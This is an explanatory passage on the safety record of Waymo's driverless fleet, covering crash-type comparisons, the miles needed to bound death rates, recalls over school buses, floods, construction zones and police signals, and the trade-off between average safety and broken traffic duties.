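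Jang compares the types of crash instead of their rates, so he doesn't need the missing mileage and can include every operator that reports to NHTSA. Single-vehicle crashes and turns across another vehicle's path make up a much smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars were struck about eight times as often as they struck another vehicle. Among human drivers the ratio is one to one, since each such crash has one striking car and one struck car.

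Waymo's figures are consistent with this. Rear-end collisions account for 88 of its roughly 183 injury crashes, and they have fallen by only 48 percent, compared with 96 percent for collisions at intersections. So the fleet does better at avoiding the collisions it causes, which is reading (b), than its total suggests. But Jang warns that the ratio would make a car look better if it braked abruptly and so got hit more often. The cars' operators also write the crash descriptions themselves. In 26 cases where the recorded contact points showed that the ADS vehicle was the striking one, a language model that read only the descriptions agreed in just 7. Jang therefore based the ratio on the contact points.

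### What miles can prove about deaths

Deaths are so rare that even a very large fleet struggles to measure them. If a fleet causes $\lambda$ deaths per mile on average, its chance of driving $n$ miles without one is $e^{-\lambda n}$. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest rate that a clean record leaves plausible:

$$e^{-\lambda n}=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \lambda\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

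*Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the US human rate at 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014. To show with 95 percent confidence that it is no worse than 1.2, a fleet needs

$$n=\frac{3}{1.2\times10^{-8}}=250\ \text{million miles without a death}.$$

The first section's figure of 90 million miles was lower because it assumed a round human rate of one fatal accident per million hours, almost three times the rate used here. The European indicative figure of $10^{-7}$ deaths per hour would require about 900 million miles without a death at 30 miles per hour.

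In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND made this calculation famous in *Driving to Safety*. Their figure was 275 million miles, which would take 100 test cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. They concluded that makers could not prove safety by test driving before they put cars on the market. The arithmetic still holds, but fleets are now much larger. Waymo drives more than 4 million miles a week, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026), and at that rate would cover 275 million miles in about 16 months.

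Waymo has therefore driven far enough that a record without deaths would prove the point, but its record includes at least one, and each death increases the distance required. *Data*, a news report on the company's Phoenix figures, describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell into the road and died after another car hit him.

| Deaths so far | Upper bound on the rate | Miles needed to match 1.2 per 100 million |
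|---|---|---|
| 0 | $3.0/n$ | 250 million |
| 1 | $4.7/n$ | 395 million |
| 2 | $6.3/n$ | 525 million |
| 3 | $7.8/n$ | 646 million |

At 4 million miles a week, Waymo's total would have reached about 360 million by early December 2026. Whether that is enough to compare its death rate with that of human drivers depends on which deaths and which drivers the comparison includes. The national rate includes rural roads and freeways, and it counts each death once, while a fleet's record includes every fatal crash involving one of its cars. Waymo says it doesn't yet have enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it reports them together with serious injuries.

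Waymo also pools all its software versions, because splitting the miles would leave too few for each. Suppose a version stays in service for eight weeks and covers 32 million miles. If nobody is seriously hurt, the upper bound is 0.09 serious-injury crashes per million miles, less than half the human rate of 0.21. For deaths, the bound is about 9 per 100 million miles, several times the human rate. An operator can therefore check each version's serious-injury rate fairly quickly, but not its death rate.

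### Stopped school buses

A vehicle can also break a specific traffic rule many times without affecting the crash rate. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus showing its stop signals and to stay stopped. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past buses showing these signals.

The company explains why in a recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software had long included a feature to keep cars from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted the movements of other road users. After that, it sometimes classified a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus as being in the way. The car then set off again while the bus's red lights were still flashing, because the software had put keeping out of the bus's way ahead of staying stopped for it.

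Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September, and the first known failure occurred on 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October, and the company installed a fix in all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 police citations and no collisions.

In a message asking Waymo about a fix, NHTSA cited 19 violations that the Austin school district had documented. By late January 2026 the district had counted 23, and its spokesperson told Education Week (2026) that the violations had continued after the recall.

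One of the later failures had a different cause, a human error that a correction to the driving software could not have prevented. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the federal accident investigators, describes an empty Waymo that stopped for a bus in Austin on 12 January. The car prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

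On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether Waymo's software fix had worked. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes the agency as writing that most of the incidents it had identified came after 17 November 2025, but notes that a query is not a finding. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports Waymo's reply that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

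The correction may have lowered the rate of incidents even though the majority came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months, and the period after the correction was much longer. If there had been 10 incidents in the first two months and 12 in the next ten, most would have come later, but the monthly rate would have fallen by about three quarters. That would be good progress if the aim were a lower rate, but the duty is to stop for every bus, and the correction did not achieve that.

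### Flooded roads, closed lanes and hand signals

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed, and kept going. Its sensors had worked, but the software's response was too weak. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. It had no final correction ready, so it narrowed the operational design domain (ODD), using weather limits and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood.

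Waymo's cars have also driven into freeway construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in Phoenix in April, in which cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where work was under way. The software had either failed to recognise the zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo suspended freeway driving, recalled 3,871 vehicles, updated them between 16 and 29 June, and resumed freeway driving on 25 June.

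By autumn the cars were entering closed lanes again. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. One robotaxi also tried to overtake police who were deliberately slowing freeway traffic, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. California's motor vehicle department called the driverless freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety" and banned it. Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide and, on 19 November, filed a recall for all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (The Straits Times) reports that Waymo said nobody had been hurt and that it was still working on a fix.

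A second recall filed the same day followed an actual collision. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* describes the crash, which happened on 8 May at a junction where police were directing traffic. A Waymo stopped when an officer signalled it to. Passing traffic then hid the officer from its sensors, and the car moved off and hit a vehicle that emerged from behind an obstruction. The instruction to stop still applied after the officer was out of sight, so a controller has to store the officer's last signal rather than rely only on what the sensors currently detect. Waymo finished updating its cars for this fault on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

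### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo vehicle hit a child near a primary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) says that she ran across the street from behind a double-parked SUV during morning drop-off, with other children and a crossing guard nearby. HeadTopics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix as New Crash Involving Child Raises Safety Concerns* puts the car's speed at about 17 mph (27 km/h) in a 25 mph zone.

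The earlier formula for hidden pedestrians shows what is in dispute. At 27 km/h, with a response time of 0.5 seconds and braking of 6 metres per second squared, a car needs about 1.1 seconds of warning to be sure of avoiding someone. A child running at 3 metres per second covers about 3.4 metres in that time. If she emerged closer to the car's path than that, the car might have been unable to avoid her once she appeared.

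NHTSA is therefore investigating whether, before the child appeared, the car was driving cautiously enough for a street near a school at drop-off time. If a careful driver would have passed the parked cars at walking pace, the car was already going too fast before the child was visible. If not, the duties don't cover this collision. The agency had not published an answer by early December.

### One fault in every car

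NHTSA's recall filings list an estimated 100 percent of the affected vehicles as having the defect, because the cars run the same software. The shared software is also why seven cars could enter the same closed lanes on one day.

The flood recall covers systems dating back to March 2022, so the weakness may have been present for up to four years before the incident that led to the recall.

Repairs also reach every car quickly. Waymo took 12 days to update its whole fleet for the school bus problem and 13 days for the construction zone problem. But an update can also introduce a fault, as the August 2025 release did, or leave part of the problem in place. Waymo tested its June correction for construction zones before releasing it, but cars were entering closed lanes again by October. As with the school buses, some of the later cases may have had different causes.

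Shared faults also weaken the statistics, because the intervals in the table assume that crashes happen independently. Suppose that, once every ten years on average, a bad update or an unusual event causes 100 serious crashes in a single day. That averages ten crashes a year, but the fleet has a 61 percent chance of going five years without any of them. A good record over hundreds of millions of miles is therefore strong evidence about everyday crashes but much weaker evidence about a rare event that affects every car at once.

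### The San Francisco power cut

In December 2025, a fire cut power to part of San Francisco and the traffic lights went out. Waymo's cars stalled at the dark signals and blocked streets. HeadTopics reports that one emergency vehicle was held up for 40 minutes, that Waymo shut down its service, and that staff had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand.

Stopping is usually a reasonable minimal risk manoeuvre for one car with a problem, because other drivers can go round it and a technician can collect it. But when dozens of cars stop in the same district, they can block the roads that ambulances, fire engines and technicians need.

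Remote help can also run short when many cars need it at once. If 800 cars ask for assistance within a few minutes, each request takes one minute, and 40 people are on duty, the last car waits about 20 minutes. On a normal day, the same 40 people could handle 2,400 requests an hour with hardly any delay. An operator that staffs for the average number of requests will therefore have too few people when the same conditions confuse many of its cars.

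Crash statistics capture little of this harm. Waymo's figures include collisions in which somebody drives into a stopped robotaxi, but not a patient's 40-minute wait for an ambulance. To reduce the harm, an operator could limit how many of its cars may be stationary in one area, give them a way to clear a lane at low speed, and rehearse for a power cut.

### Does a better average excuse a broken duty?

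Waymo estimates that its fleet prevents one serious-injury crash every eight days. If that is right and average human drivers made the same trips instead, taking all its cars off the road for a month would lead to about four more such crashes. The school-bus failures listed in the recall caused no collisions. In the Austin case that federal investigators described, five human drivers passed the same bus. Someone who cares only about the number of people hurt could reasonably conclude that the fleet should keep driving while engineers work on the fault.

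But the average is a poor guide to whether the fault matters. Suppose one illegal pass in 10,000 seriously injured a child. Thirty passes a year would add 0.003 expected crashes a year to the fleet's record, too few to detect. Yet each pass would expose children to several hundred thousand times the fleet's usual risk over the same 20 metres of road.

Waymo also didn't use its average safety record as an excuse. Its safety board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally and still decided on a recall. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions*, Hogan doubts that the robotaxi at the police roadblock would have done much harm, since these cars are good at avoiding collisions. But he thinks even a small chance of a runaway robotaxi is unacceptable to regulators and the company.

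The two claims conflict most if the only choice is to run the whole fleet or stop it. In practice, regulators and operators can usually restrict just the part that fails. California banned driverless Waymos from freeways but left them on city streets, where the evidence of fewer injuries comes from. School districts in Austin and Atlanta asked for a pause during pick-up and drop-off hours, which would have given up only a small part of the benefit. A broken duty is then a reason to limit the fleet until the repair works, but only narrowly, because the fleet causes fewer injuries on average.

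Waymo's comparison with human drivers covers only surface streets, because its cars have driven too few freeway miles for a statistical result. The company therefore could not cite a better crash record than human drivers on freeways, where its cars kept entering closed lanes.
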